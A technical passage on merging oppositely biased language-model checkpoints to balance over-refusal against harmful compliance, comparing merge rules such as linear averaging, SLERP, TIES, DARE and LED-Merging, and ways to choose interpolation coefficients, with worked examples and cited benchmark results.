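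The researchers did not merge any models, but their results provide a baseline for judging a merge. If we treat the 1,400/600 model as the cautious parent and the 1,000/1,400 model as the permissive one, their rates average 1.3% unsafe answers and 3.0% over-refusal. A single run on the average of the two mixtures, 1,200/1,000, did slightly better on both. The 1,400/1,400 model also beat the cautious parent on both rates, so that parent was not on the Pareto front. These differences are small, however, since 0.35 percentage points of unsafe answers is seven of the 2,000 validation prompts.

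Changing the data proportions does not always push a model in the expected direction. *DataRx* (2026) added safety examples while fine-tuning models on school mathematics problems. When the examples came from the BeaverTails dataset, a larger share of them made the model less safe. With the Aegis dataset, a small share improved safety considerably, but a larger share sometimes undid part of the gain. When safety did improve, over-refusal generally increased too.

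Developers of guard models have deliberately trained oppositely biased pairs by varying data proportions. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), doubling the share of safe examples in a balanced training set made a classifier more permissive on borderline cases. The team trained a strict classifier and a loose one, had both vote on each text, and labeled it "controversial" if they disagreed. The team did not merge the two classifiers. However, the report describes the strict classifier as the one with extra safe examples, which contradicts its finding. Developers should test the parents to determine which is stricter rather than infer it from their training settings.

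### How far to push

The parents have to fall on opposite sides of the target, each by more than the measurement error. If a model's true over-refusal rate is 5%, a test with 500 prompts measures it with a standard error of about one percentage point. A permissive parent that scores 4% may therefore still exceed a 5% ceiling, and one that scores 2% is a safer choice.

Pushing the parents much further apart than this makes the merge less predictable. The quadratic formula for the scores of models between the two parents leaves out terms that grow with the cube of the distance between the parents, so doubling that distance makes the error about eight times as large. Averaging the parents' weights also becomes a less reliable substitute for averaging their outputs.

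A wide gap between the parents may also bring no benefit. In the threshold example, parents with thresholds of 0.5 and 2.5 refused 31% and 0.6% of harmless requests. Parents with less extreme thresholds of 1.2 and 1.8 would refuse 11.5% and 3.6%, and their average threshold would still be 1.5.

### Mixing the rewards

The most direct test of mild against extreme parents comes from reinforcement learning with several rewards. In the standard method, rewarded soups, a developer trains one parent on each reward, then merges the parents using each reward's desired weight as the coefficient for its parent. In *Bone Soups*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead train every parent on a mixture of all the rewards, with a different reward dominant in each.

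They explain the idea with a model that has only two weights, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²
r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The first reward, r₁, is highest at (1, 1), and the second, r₂, is highest at (3, −1). If the developer values them equally, the best model is at (2, −0.6), but the midpoint of the two single-reward parents is (2, 0). They differ because r₂ is four times as sensitive to y as r₁, which a plain average doesn't account for. As the developer shifts weight from one reward to the other, the best model moves along a curve from (1, 1) to (3, −1). A straight line between the ends strays far from the curve, while a line between two nearby points on it stays close.

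Let β be the weight that each parent gives to its main reward, with 1 − β going to the other. Xie and colleagues work out the case of β = 0.6, and the same calculation gives the other rows. The last column is the difference between the merged model's average reward and the highest possible average reward.

| β | Midpoint of the parents | Shortfall in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (single rewards) | (2, 0) | 0.9 |
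| 0.8 | (2, −0.44) | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | (2, −0.53) | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | (2, −0.58) | 0.0006 |

With real models, the method has four steps:

1. Train parents briefly, for 20% of the planned steps, with β at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and keep the value whose merges give the best front.
2. Train the parents in full with that β.
3. Convert the desired reward weights into merging coefficients. With two rewards, if the desired weight on the first is μ, its parent's coefficient is (μ − (1 − β))/(2β − 1). For β = 0.7 and μ = 0.6, this is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.
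4. Move the merged model slightly further from the model that training started from, by an amount chosen on validation data.

The conversion in the third step matters because each parent has already been trained on a mix of both rewards. When Xie and colleagues used the desired weights directly instead, one of three question-answering fronts was worse than the rewarded-soups front, and the other two were only slightly better. With β = 0.6, ordinary interpolation covers only desired weights between 0.4 and 0.6. A weight of 0.8 requires extrapolating beyond the parents, with coefficients of 2 and −1.

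Xie and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2 7B and on T5-large, an older and smaller language model. They scored each front by its hypervolume, the area of the reward space that its models dominate. A larger hypervolume is better, but values can be compared only within a row.

| Rewards | Single-reward parents | Mixed-reward parents |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Helpful and humorous | 1.12 | 1.24 |
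| Faithful and preferred summaries | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| Factual and relevant | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Complete and relevant | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Factual and complete | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Mixed rewards performed best in every comparison, and using a mixture mattered more than which one was used. On the question-answering tasks, rewarded soups ranked last of twelve methods, behind even eight randomly chosen mixtures.

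The geometry may not fully explain the gain. The final extrapolation step improved the front for helpfulness and harmlessness, and nothing indicates that rewarded soups had the same benefit. The single-reward runs were also less stable. A run that rewarded only factual accuracy drifted from its starting point fast enough to trigger an early stop, and the resulting model was less factual than one trained on mixed rewards. Some of the gain therefore comes from better parents, not from a better line between them. All the scores come from reward models and GPT-4, without human judges.

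Even so, the results favor moderately biased parents over extreme ones. The case should be stronger for a developer with a single target, who does not need merges to cover a wide range of preferences. The argument has a limit, though, because as β approaches 0.5, the two parents become the same model, the one a single run with equal weights would have produced. In the toy example, that run has no shortfall. Merging is useful only because developers rarely know in advance which weights will produce the refusal rates they want.

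Xie and colleagues also warn against a β that is too small, because nearly identical parents give the developer less control over the result.

### Overtrained parents

Training a parent for too long can also make it overshoot, and researchers have studied this more than they have studied opposed behavior. Overtraining is easy to confuse with over-correction, but an overtrained parent has trained past its lowest validation loss, while an over-corrected parent may have trained only briefly on a lopsided mixture. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes an opposed pair, in which one parent forgot too much and the other too little. Overtraining experiments mostly merge specialists in different subjects, all trained for the same relative length of time.

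In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) fine-tuned five specialists from each of three Qwen 3.5 models, with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. The specialists covered mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety, with 10,000 training examples for each subject. They saved checkpoints at eight points between 0.25 and 5 times T*, the step at which each specialist's validation loss was lowest. At each point they merged all five specialists under five rules: simple averaging, task arithmetic with a tuned coefficient, greedy soup, TIES, and DARE+TIES, which drops weight changes at random and enlarges the rest before applying TIES.

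The best training length depended on the merging rule. Simple averaging had its highest mean score across the four subjects other than safety when the specialists stopped training before T*, and that score was 14 to 23 points lower by 5 times T*. The 4B model's mathematics score fell from 64.8% at 0.25 times T* to 20.3% at 5 times T*. TIES did best at 1.5 to 3 times T* for the two smaller models and at 3 to 5 times T* for the largest. The best TIES scores were 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than the TIES scores at T*, depending on model size.

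To assess safety, they measured how often the merged model refused harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The table shows the refusal rate for four of the eight training lengths and the highest rate at any length.

| Size | Merge rule | 0.25× | 1× | 3× | 5× | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | Simple averaging | 2.5% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 8.5% (2×) |
| 0.8B | Task arithmetic | 5.0% | 9.0% | 8.0% | 7.0% | 10.0% (2×) |
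| 0.8B | TIES | 22.5% | 20.0% | 17.5% | 21.0% | 24.0% (1.5×) |
| 0.8B | DARE+TIES | 21.0% | 19.0% | 21.0% | 19.5% | 23.5% (1.5×) |
| 0.8B | Greedy soup | 2.5% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% | 9.0% (2×) |
| 2B | Simple averaging | 5.0% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 3.0% | 12.5% (1×) |
| 2B | Task arithmetic | 9.5% | 30.0% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 30.5% (3×) |
| 2B | TIES | 35.0% | 36.0% | 16.5% | 23.5% | 36.0% (1×) |
| 2B | DARE+TIES | 34.0% | 37.5% | 40.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% (5×) |
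| 2B | Greedy soup | 3.5% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 2.5% | 12.5% (1×) |
| 4B | Simple averaging | 24.0% | 25.5% | 17.0% | 6.0% | 25.5% (1×) |
| 4B | Task arithmetic | 49.0% | 42.0% | 50.0% | 44.0% | 50.0% (3×) |
| 4B | TIES | 51.5% | 53.5% | 68.5% | 64.0% | 68.5% (3×) |
| 4B | DARE+TIES | 50.0% | 53.5% | 60.0% | 61.5% | 61.5% (5×) |
| 4B | Greedy soup | 22.5% | 23.0% | 17.0% | 7.0% | 23.0% (1×) |

At 4B, TIES reached 68.5%, while simple averaging never exceeded 25.5%. One likely reason is that averaging five specialists applies only a fifth of the safety specialist's changes. Averaging two parents equally would apply half of each parent's changes, so it should do less damage.

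Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that longer training makes each specialist more accurate on its own subject but adds noise that differs between specialists, and that TIES removes much of this noise before averaging. They recommend training specialists for 2 to 5 times T* when merging with TIES or DARE+TIES. Their results only partly support this. At 2B, refusal under TIES fell by more than half between 1× and 3× T*. Task arithmetic also had higher average accuracy than TIES at 2B and 4B, both at T* (58.2% against 51.1% at 4B) and when each rule used its best training length for each subject (62.3% against 59.8%).

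The refusal results are also hard to apply to a behavioral target, because the experiment did not measure over-refusal. A merge that refuses 68.5% of harmful requests might be good at recognizing harm, or it might refuse many harmless requests too. Kozodoi and colleagues also note that they used one model family and one recipe (LoRA on a compressed base, with a constant learning rate), that they ran the rules that involve chance only once, and that their explanation is a hypothesis.

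Horoi and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about TIES. They trained image classifiers on eight tasks and T5 models on seven, for 2 to 2,048 steps, and merged the models at each length. When they trained all the weights of T5-Base, the individual models improved from 78.2% to 81.9% between 256 and 2,048 steps, but TIES merges got 4.5 points worse. Simple averaging was the only rule whose merges did not get worse, although it was also the least accurate. With LoRA, merges got worse under every rule, and TIES lost the most, with drops of over 16 points on images and 9.9 on language.

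Their explanation is that late in training, models mostly memorize hard examples. They compared image classifiers that had trained on a particular example with ones that had not. For the hardest examples, training on one raised a model's confidence in the right answer by 0.21 after 256 steps and by 0.45 after 2,048. For easy examples, the difference never exceeded 0.01. Merging destroyed much of what the models had memorized, as it does with other changes that only one parent has. The hardest 30% of examples made up more than half of those that the merged models forgot. However, leaving the hardest examples out of training made the merges worse.

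Kozodoi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their larger models, compressed base, constant learning rate and higher LoRA rank (the width of the thin matrices), 16 instead of 8. Horoi and colleagues found that a higher rank reduces the damage from overtraining. But TIES still got worse when they fully fine-tuned T5 with a constant learning rate, so the learning rate schedule alone cannot explain the difference. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

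For opposed parents, it is safer to create the bias through data or reward weights and to stop each run when its validation score levels off. When Horoi and colleagues tried a stopping rule like this on T5, training ended after 269 steps on average, and TIES merges reached 77.0%, compared with 72.2% after 2,048 steps. Saving a few earlier and later checkpoints from each run takes only extra storage and lets the developer test whether a particular pair merges better before or after the stopping point.

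## How merge rules treat conflicting changes

Training two parents toward opposite errors often moves the same weight in opposite directions. Suppose fine-tuning raised one weight by 0.9 in the cautious parent and lowered it by 0.5 in the permissive one. (The units are arbitrary, and real changes are far smaller.) Depending on the merge rule, the merged weight can end up 0.2 above its base value, 0.9 above it, or exactly at it.

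### Averages and free coefficients

Suppose one checkpoint raises a weight by 0.9 and the other lowers it by 0.5. Linear averaging, with α as the second checkpoint's share, changes the weight by 0.9(1 − α) − 0.5α = 0.9 − 1.4α. The change is +0.2 at the midpoint, and the two changes cancel when α is about 0.64.

Task arithmetic gives each parent its own coefficient, so the merged model is θ₀ + λ_A τ_A + λ_B τ_B. With m for the average of the two task vectors and d for half their difference, as before,

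λ_A τ_A + λ_B τ_B = (λ_A + λ_B)m + (λ_A − λ_B)d

The sum of the coefficients sets the strength of the changes the parents share, and the difference sets how far the merged model leans toward one parent. Interpolation fixes the sum at 1. A sum of 0.8 would scale the shared changes to 80% of their strength, including any that help both parents follow instructions.

Coefficients below 0 or above 1 extrapolate beyond the parents, which can help if both parents are on the same side of the target. For example, if they refuse 12% and 8% of harmless requests and the ceiling is 5%, a straight line through the two rates reaches 5% at α = 1.75. But the correction to the straight line, −½α(1 − α)dᵀHd (where d is the full difference between the parents), changes sign outside the parents, so positive curvature raises the refusal rate there instead of lowering it. At α = 1.75 the correction is more than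 five times as large as at the midpoint.

Extrapolation also amplifies noise. Using a simple noise model, *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the disturbance from a merge grows in proportion to the merge coefficient. If the noise in the two task vectors is independent and equally large, coefficients of −0.75 and 1.75 leave 2.7 times as much noise as an equal average.

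### SLERP

Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, follows an arc instead of a straight line, so that merging two vectors of equal length gives a third of the same length. If Ω is the angle between the task vectors, the merged task vector is

[sin((1 − α)Ω)/sin Ω] τ_A + [sin(αΩ)/sin Ω] τ_B

At the SLERP midpoint, both coefficients equal 1/(2 cos(Ω/2)), which is 0.71 for perpendicular vectors. The example weight would change by 0.71 × (0.9 − 0.5) = +0.28. SLERP therefore cancels opposed changes as averaging does, but leaves a larger net change.

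The result of SLERP depends on whether developers apply it to the full weights or to the task vectors. With full weights, the result is practically the linear average, because fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the two parents' weight vectors are almost parallel. If the distance between the parents is 1% of the length of their weight vectors, the angle is about 0.01 radians and each midpoint coefficient is 0.500006, compared with 0.5 for the linear average. The merging tool in PaddlePaddle, Baidu's deep-learning software, by default switches to linear interpolation when the cosine of the angle exceeds 0.9995 (an angle below about 1.8 degrees).

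Task vectors can be much further apart. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, trained Google's Gemma 7B model several times by reinforcement learning with the same reward, changing only the order of the prompts. The task vectors were close to perpendicular. The average of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 29% shorter than either, so averaging pulls the merged model back toward its starting point. SLERP restores the length. In their tests, models merged with SLERP consistently earned higher rewards than linearly averaged ones but drifted slightly further from the starting model. *Improving General Text Embedding Model* (2024) likewise attributes SLERP's advantage over averaging to the length of the merged vector. A developer could also lengthen an average by using task arithmetic with larger coefficients.

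The extra length from SLERP can be harmful when the parents are opposed. At an angle of 120 degrees, SLERP's midpoint adds both task vectors at full strength, and at 170 degrees it multiplies each by 5.7. The average of two such vectors is short because the parents' changes mostly cancel, and SLERP magnifies what remains.

### TIES

Averaging can also destroy skills. If a mathematics specialist needs a weight to rise and a coding specialist happened to lower it, the average weakens a change that one of them depends on. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, designed a rule to prevent this:

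1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest changes (typically the top 20%) and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. Take a disjoint mean: average only the changes that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros.
4. Multiply the result by a scaling factor λ and add it to the base.

In the example, 0.9 − 0.5 is positive, so TIES discards the −0.5 and keeps the full +0.9 (with λ = 1). With only two parents, TIES always keeps the larger of two conflicting changes. *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?* (2024) describes a simpler rule, MagMax, which keeps the largest change at every weight and would also keep the +0.9 here.

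When the parents' changes to a weight have opposite signs, TIES thus keeps one parent's change instead of finding a value in between. The merged model can still be balanced if TIES keeps some changes from each parent. Suppose four weights affect refusal equally, positive changes make the model more cautious, and all the changes survive trimming.

| Weight | τ_A | τ_B | Linear average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
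| 1 | +0.9 | −0.5 | +0.20 | +0.9 |
| 2 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.25 | −0.8 |
| 3 | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.10 | +0.6 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.7 | −0.10 | −0.7 |
| Total | +2.3 | −2.4 | −0.05 | 0 |

Both rules give a total near zero. The linear average does this by keeping every weight close to its base value. The TIES merge is further from the base than either parent, at a distance of 1.52 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and its balance depends on large opposite changes offsetting each other on every prompt. If weights 1 and 3 matter mainly for questions about chemistry and weights 2 and 4 for questions about hacking, the TIES model will be too cautious about chemistry and too permissive about hacking.

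The balance also depends on the parents' changes being about equally large. Multiplying every change in τ_A by the same factor gives these totals:

| Changes in τ_A | Weights where θ_A wins | Linear total | TIES total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 of 4 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Doubled | 3 of 4 | +1.10 | +3.2 |
| Tripled | 4 of 4 | +2.25 | +6.9 |

In the last row, TIES returns the cautious parent. A longer run or a higher learning rate can make one parent's changes larger, so a developer should compare the lengths of the task vectors before using TIES.

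In linear averaging, raising α easily corrects such an imbalance. The scaling factor in TIES can't correct it, because it only moves the merged model toward or away from the base. A developer can instead multiply the task vectors by different amounts before the sign election, but then the merged weights can jump as the multipliers change. Weight 1 flips from positive to negative once the permissive parent's multiplier exceeds 1.8 times the cautious parent's. The guarantee that some coefficient hits a single target assumes that the weights change continuously, so it does not strictly apply here, although jumps in billions of separate weights may average out.

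When only one parent has changed a parameter, an equal average halves that change. TIES keeps it at full strength if it survives trimming, because the other parent has no opposing change. This preserves accidental effects of training as well as skills.

Yadav and colleagues' experiments support the idea that signs matter. Reversing the signs of the largest 20% or 30% of a model's changes steadily destroyed its performance, while reversing the rest did little. They also merged eleven specialists using the signs from a model trained on all eleven tasks. This raised the average score from 66.4 with elected signs to 72.0, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1. But those specialists had different tasks, and each weight had a sign that worked best for the group. When two parents have overshot in opposite directions, the best change to a weight may be close to zero, which TIES can't produce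 if both parents' changes survive trimming.

Sign election also accounts for only part of TIES's gains. On T5-base, removing it lowered the validation score from 74.5 to 73.1, while removing the scaling factor lowered it to 72.0. When the researchers merged ten BERT models trained on the same reasoning task, simple averaging scored 59.9 and TIES scored 72.2. Task arithmetic, which does not resolve conflicts, scored 71.8, so it achieved most of the same improvement.

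### DARE

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a preparatory step called DARE, for "drop and rescale". It sets each change to zero with probability p and divides the surviving changes by 1 − p. If p is 0.9, a change of +0.9 becomes 0 nine times out of ten and +9 otherwise, so its expected value is still +0.9. The researchers prove that the expected output of a linear layer stays the same and find that language models often keep their abilities after losing 90% or even 99% of their changes.

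Dropping most changes makes direct conflicts rare. With p at 0.9 and equal averaging afterward, the example has four possible outcomes:

| Surviving changes | Probability | Merged change |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 0 |
| Only the cautious parent's | 9% | +4.5 |
| Only the permissive parent's | 9% | −2.5 |
| Both | 1% | +2.0 |

The average outcome is +0.2, the same as without DARE. The opposed changes still cancel, but across many weights instead of within each one. DARE followed by averaging is therefore a noisy version of linear averaging and, unlike TIES, it does not favor the parent with larger changes.

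DARE also alters how TIES behaves. With p at 0.9 and no further trimming, both changes reach the election in only 1% of cases, and when only one survives, nothing opposes it. The expected result is +0.45, close to the +0.4 from adding the two changes and far from the +0.9 of plain TIES. A change of +1.0 in both parents would grow to +1.9 on average, so the developer would need a λ of about 0.5 to bring it back near the linear average.

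DARE works only when fine-tuning has made only small changes to the weights. Yu and colleagues report that changes from ordinary fine-tuning usually stay within 0.002, and that DARE fails when continued pre-training has pushed them to around 0.03. A parent checkpoint that became over-corrected through very heavy training could be closer to that limit. The result also depends on which changes DARE randomly drops, so a developer has to save the merged model or the random seed.

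### Comparisons between the rules

No rule is best for every pair of models. *SimMerge* (Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues, 2026) merged 240 pairs of 7-billion-parameter models in equal parts. Each pair combined a specialist in one subject with a model trained on another. Linear averaging gave the best result for 96 pairs, SLERP for 88 and TIES for 56. The ranking changed with the subject. On mathematics, TIES closed 83.3% of the gap between the other model and the specialist. On multilingual tasks, the figure was −10.2%, meaning the merge did worse than the model with no multilingual training.

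Bolton and colleagues then trained a small network to choose the rule from comparisons of the parents that take little compute, such as the distance between their weights and the divergence between their predictions. The rules it chose closed 65.0% of the gap on average, compared with 41.8% for linear averaging, the best single rule. But the network had to learn from hundreds of finished merges, which a developer with one pair of parents does not have, so trying all three rules on that pair would be less work.

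*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merged varied checkpoints from four model families and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Only task arithmetic reliably improved on both the base model and every individual checkpoint. TIES and several more elaborate rules brought no gains, and they made performance worse without proper tuning.

Merging can also severely damage general abilities. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic*, merged two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that each solved more than 95% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test. The model merged with task arithmetic solved 26.6%, and the one merged with TIES solved 24.4%. In their tests, models merged by the standard rules often repeated themselves endlessly.

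Lin and colleagues blame the fact that over 80% of the merged weights match neither parent. Their rule starts with one parent and replaces selected weights, about 5% to 15% of each layer, with the other parent's exact values. But in-between values can't be harmful in themselves, since the merges of Qwen3-4B releases described earlier consisted of them and worked well. When the parents have opposite biases, replacing so few weights might also leave the merged model nearly as biased as the parent it started from.

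These comparisons mostly involve models with different skills, where the aim is to keep as much as possible of each. The clearest exception is a comparison of merge rules in unlearning, where the parent models erred in opposite directions. When parents have opposite biases, the aim is to cancel them, which linear averaging does directly.

### A coefficient for each layer

The rules so far use the same settings throughout the network. A developer can instead give each layer its own interpolation coefficient, so that layer l of the merged model is (1 − α_l)θ_A + α_l θ_B, computed from that layer's weights. Arcee AI's *mergekit*, a widely used open-source merging toolkit, supports this and can also vary the coefficient within a layer.

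With a single coefficient, every merge lies on the line between the parents. Separate coefficients for different layers allow many more combinations, some of which may have better trade-offs. For example, if the cautious parent's early layers are better at recognizing disguised harmful requests but its late layers are too quick to refuse, the developer can weight the early layers toward the cautious parent and the late layers toward the permissive one. Researchers have used layer-wise averaging to recover skills that alignment training had weakened.

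Setting separate coefficients for different layers makes the search much larger. Testing five values of one coefficient takes five evaluations. Testing every combination of five values takes 625 for four groups of layers, and about 2 × 10²² for 32 separate layers. Developers can shrink the search by letting the coefficient change gradually with depth, which *mergekit* supports, so that two numbers determine all 32 coefficients. They can also use evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly modify the best merges found so far. Crisostomi reports a method that reduces the computation needed for evaluation in such searches by a factor of up to 50.

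The best score in a large search can also be partly luck. If each merge's over-refusal rate has a standard error of one percentage point and the errors are independent, the best-looking of 625 equally good merges will appear about three points better than it is. The developer therefore needs to test the winner on fresh prompts, and any comparison with a hyperparameter search has to count all of these evaluations.

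### LED-Merging, a rule for safety conflicts

Some researchers have designed rules specifically to protect safety training. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, argue that the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance, and that safety and other skills often depend on the same weights. Their method has three steps:

1. Locate: for each task, run example questions and answers through the fine-tuned model and the base. Score every weight by multiplying its value by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the model's answers depend on it.
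2. Elect: keep only the weights that score near the top in both models.
3. Disjoin: if two task vectors have elected the same weight, remove it from both.

LED-Merging multiplies what remains of each task vector by a scaling factor and adds it to the base. In the running example, if the weight is important to both parents, the method discards both changes and leaves the weight at its base value. If the weight is important only to the cautious parent, the method keeps the +0.9 change and scales it.

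Ma and colleagues merged an instruction-following version of Mistral-7B with a model specialized for mathematics. They measured how often each model gave harmful answers to HarmBench requests and how many GSM8K problems it solved.

| Model | Harmful answers | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following parent | 54.75% | 50.19% |
| Mathematics parent | 46.00% | 75.36% |
| Task arithmetic | 55.75% | 60.88% |
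| TIES | 62.00% | 59.21% |
| LED-Merging | 16.00% | 50.34% |
| LED-Merging without the third step | 63.00% | 72.93% |

The model merged with LED-Merging gave far fewer harmful answers than either parent but was no better at mathematics than the instruction-following parent. The last two rows show that the third step caused both effects.

The case for merging was weaker with Llama-3-8B. The instruction-following parent gave harmful answers to 21.5% of requests and solved 81.1% of the mathematics problems. When LED-Merging combined it with a mathematics specialist, the merged model gave harmful answers to 21.0% of requests and solved 49.9% of the problems, so on these two tests the developer would have done better to keep the parent. The method worked better with a coding specialist. Harmful answers fell to 14.75%, and the merged model solved 47.2% of the problems in MBPP, a programming test,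 compared with 33.6% for the specialist.

None of these experiments measured over-refusal, and Ma and colleagues warn that some merged models seem safe only because they can no longer follow instructions.

LED-Merging also requires more than simple rules such as linear averaging, which takes only two saved files and one coefficient. It needs the base model, example data for each task, enough memory to compute gradients, and a separate scaling factor and cutoff for each parent, with the cutoffs chosen by grid search. Changing these settings can improve one measure while worsening another. In one Mistral test, keeping very few changes from the instruction-following parent reduced harmful answers to 7.75% but lowered the mathematics score to 42.4%.

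The third step makes LED-Merging a doubtful choice for oppositely biased parents. It relies on the parents having different jobs and important weights that overlap only in part. For two parents that differ in caution, the first step would use the same example requests, and both parents would probably depend on many of the same weights when deciding whether to refuse. LED-Merging would return those weights to their base values, discarding much of what each parent had learned about refusing.

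## Choosing the interpolation coefficient

A developer who has two parents and uses linear averaging has only α left to set. A target with two ceilings may not determine it, since many coefficients may meet both ceilings, or none. A common way to turn the target into a selection rule is to minimize one rate subject to a ceiling on the other. In the invented example, the rule could be

minimize over-refusal(α) subject to harmful compliance(α) ≤ 2%

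If the lowest over-refusal rate this allows is 5% or less, the merge meets the target. If it is higher, no merge on this line meets the target, but the developer still learns how close a merge of these parents can come to it.

*C-ΔΘ* (2026), which edits weights to make a model refuse selectively, applies this kind of rule with the roles reversed. It treats a setting as deployable only if the model refuses at most 10% of benign prompts, and compares methods by how many harmful prompts their models refuse under that cap.

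### The cost of trying a coefficient

Testing a new value of a training setting requires a new training run. Once the parent checkpoints exist, testing a new α requires only an evaluation, in which the merged model answers the test prompts and the developer scores the answers. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) similarly distinguishes settings that require retraining from settings that a developer can tune on a finished model, such as a confidence threshold. In the compute needed to tune it, α resembles the second kind.

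Evaluations still take time, because language models generate their answers one token at a time. In *SLIM*, Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026) used 5.2 GPU-hours for 36 evaluations of merged 9-billion-parameter models, or about nine minutes each. At that rate, testing α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 would take less than two hours on one GPU. Larger models take longer to evaluate, and *αTransfer* (2026) proposes searching for coefficients on a smaller model. For opposed parents, the developer would first have to train a smaller pair with the same biases.

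### Three measurements for two parents

SLIM, short for simplex-lattice interpolation merging, reduces the number of evaluations by fitting a quadratic to a few measured scores and choosing the coefficients from the fitted curve. It applies to any number T of parents whose coefficients λ₁, …, λ_T are non-negative and sum to one. Under that condition, every quadratic can be written as

q(λ) = Σ β_k λ_k + Σ β_ij λ_i λ_j

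where the second sum runs over all pairs of parents. Constants and squares drop out because the coefficients sum to one, so that, for example, λ₁² equals λ₁ minus the products of λ₁ with all the other coefficients. This leaves T unknowns for the parents and T(T−1)/2 for the pairs, which makes T(T+1)/2 in all. Evaluating each parent alone and each pair merged in equal parts gives exactly that many equations. Eight parents require 36 evaluations, and two parents require three.

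For two parents, the quadratic is

q(α) = (1 − α)β_A + αβ_B + β_AB α(1 − α)

Let f_A, f_B and f_M be the measured scores of the two parents and their midpoint. Setting α to 0 and 1 gives β_A = f_A and β_B = f_B. At the midpoint, f_M = (f_A + f_B)/2 + β_AB/4, so

β_AB = 4f_M − 2f_A − 2f_B

This is the earlier curvature formula with β_AB in place of −½dᵀHd. The midpoint measurement replaces the second derivatives, which would be hard to compute for a refusal rate.

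In the invented example, the parents refuse 18% and 2% of harmless requests and answer 0.5% and 9% of dangerous ones. Suppose their midpoint refuses 5.5% and answers 1.5%, so it narrowly misses the target. Then β_AB is 22 − 36 − 4 = −18 for over-refusal and 6 − 1 − 18 = −13 for harmful compliance, and the fitted curves, in percent, are

over-refusal = 18 − 34α + 18α²
harmful compliance = 0.5 − 4.5α + 13α²

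Over-refusal is at most 5% when α is at least 0.532, and harmful compliance is at most 2% when α is at most 0.554. The selection rule therefore gives α = 0.554, with a predicted over-refusal rate of 4.7%.

Quadratics are less reliable for rates near zero. The second curve dips to 0.1% near α = 0.17, below both parents' rates, and would have gone negative if the midpoint's rate had been 1.2%. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAP*, avoid impossible values by passing the quadratic through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that stays between fixed limits. With three measurements, this is equivalent to fitting the quadratic to each rate's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). This changes the acceptable range of α in the example to 0.54 to 0.59.

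α = 0.55 satisfies both ceilings under either fit, so it is a sensible fourth merge to test. The fourth measurement also tests the quadratic fit, which the first three cannot do because a quadratic can fit any three points exactly.

MAP does not require the coefficients to sum to one, so with two task vectors it has six unknowns per measure instead of three. It aims to trace a whole Pareto front. For pairs of image-classification tasks, MAP used 30 evaluations to produce a front about as good as the one a direct search found with 200. In random comparisons between solutions from the two fronts, MAP's scored higher 49.8% of the time.

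### How well the quadratic predicts

Jeong and colleagues tested SLIM on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used eight fine-tuned versions of each model: two each for instruction following, mathematics and coding, one for translation and one for safety. They fitted the quadratic to the 36 parents and pairs, then predicted the scores of 150 random mixtures of all eight. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured scores, and the average absolute error on a 100-point scale.

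| Score | Gemma: rank correlation | Gemma: error | Llama: rank correlation | Llama: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five below | 0.936 | 1.9 | 0.959 | 1.1 |
| Instruction following | 0.97 | 2.6 | 0.96 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics | −0.24 | 4.9 | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| Coding | 0.86 | 1.9 | 0.70 | 1.9 |
| Translation | 0.63 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| Safety | 0.94 | 9.2 | 0.95 | 4.4 |

The quadratic predicted the average score well, but it ranked the mixtures worse than chance on Gemma's mathematics score. A scoring fault may have contributed, because one of the mathematics parents scored 5.8% when the automatic scorer did not recognize its answer format. The fit had no spare measurements, so one misleading score distorts the whole surface. But the corresponding Llama parent had the same problem, and the correlation for Llama was still 0.85.

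For a behavioral target, the safety row is more worrying. The quadratic ranked the mixtures almost perfectly on safety, which is enough to find the safest one. But checking whether a mixture stays under a 2% ceiling requires predicting its actual rate, and an average error of 9.2 points is far too large for that.

Merges of two parents are closer to the case at hand. Jeong and colleagues tested all 28 pairs at one-third and two-thirds of the way between the parents. The error in the average score was 1.7 points for Gemma and 1.4 for Llama, with a worst case of 8.1. Errors in a single rate may well be larger, since averaging five scores cancels some of the error.

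The predictions were also too high at the chosen coefficients. For Gemma, SLIM predicted a safety score of 96.0, but the merged model scored 84.4. Picking the highest point on a fitted curve generally carries this risk, because the curve tends to overestimate the true score there.

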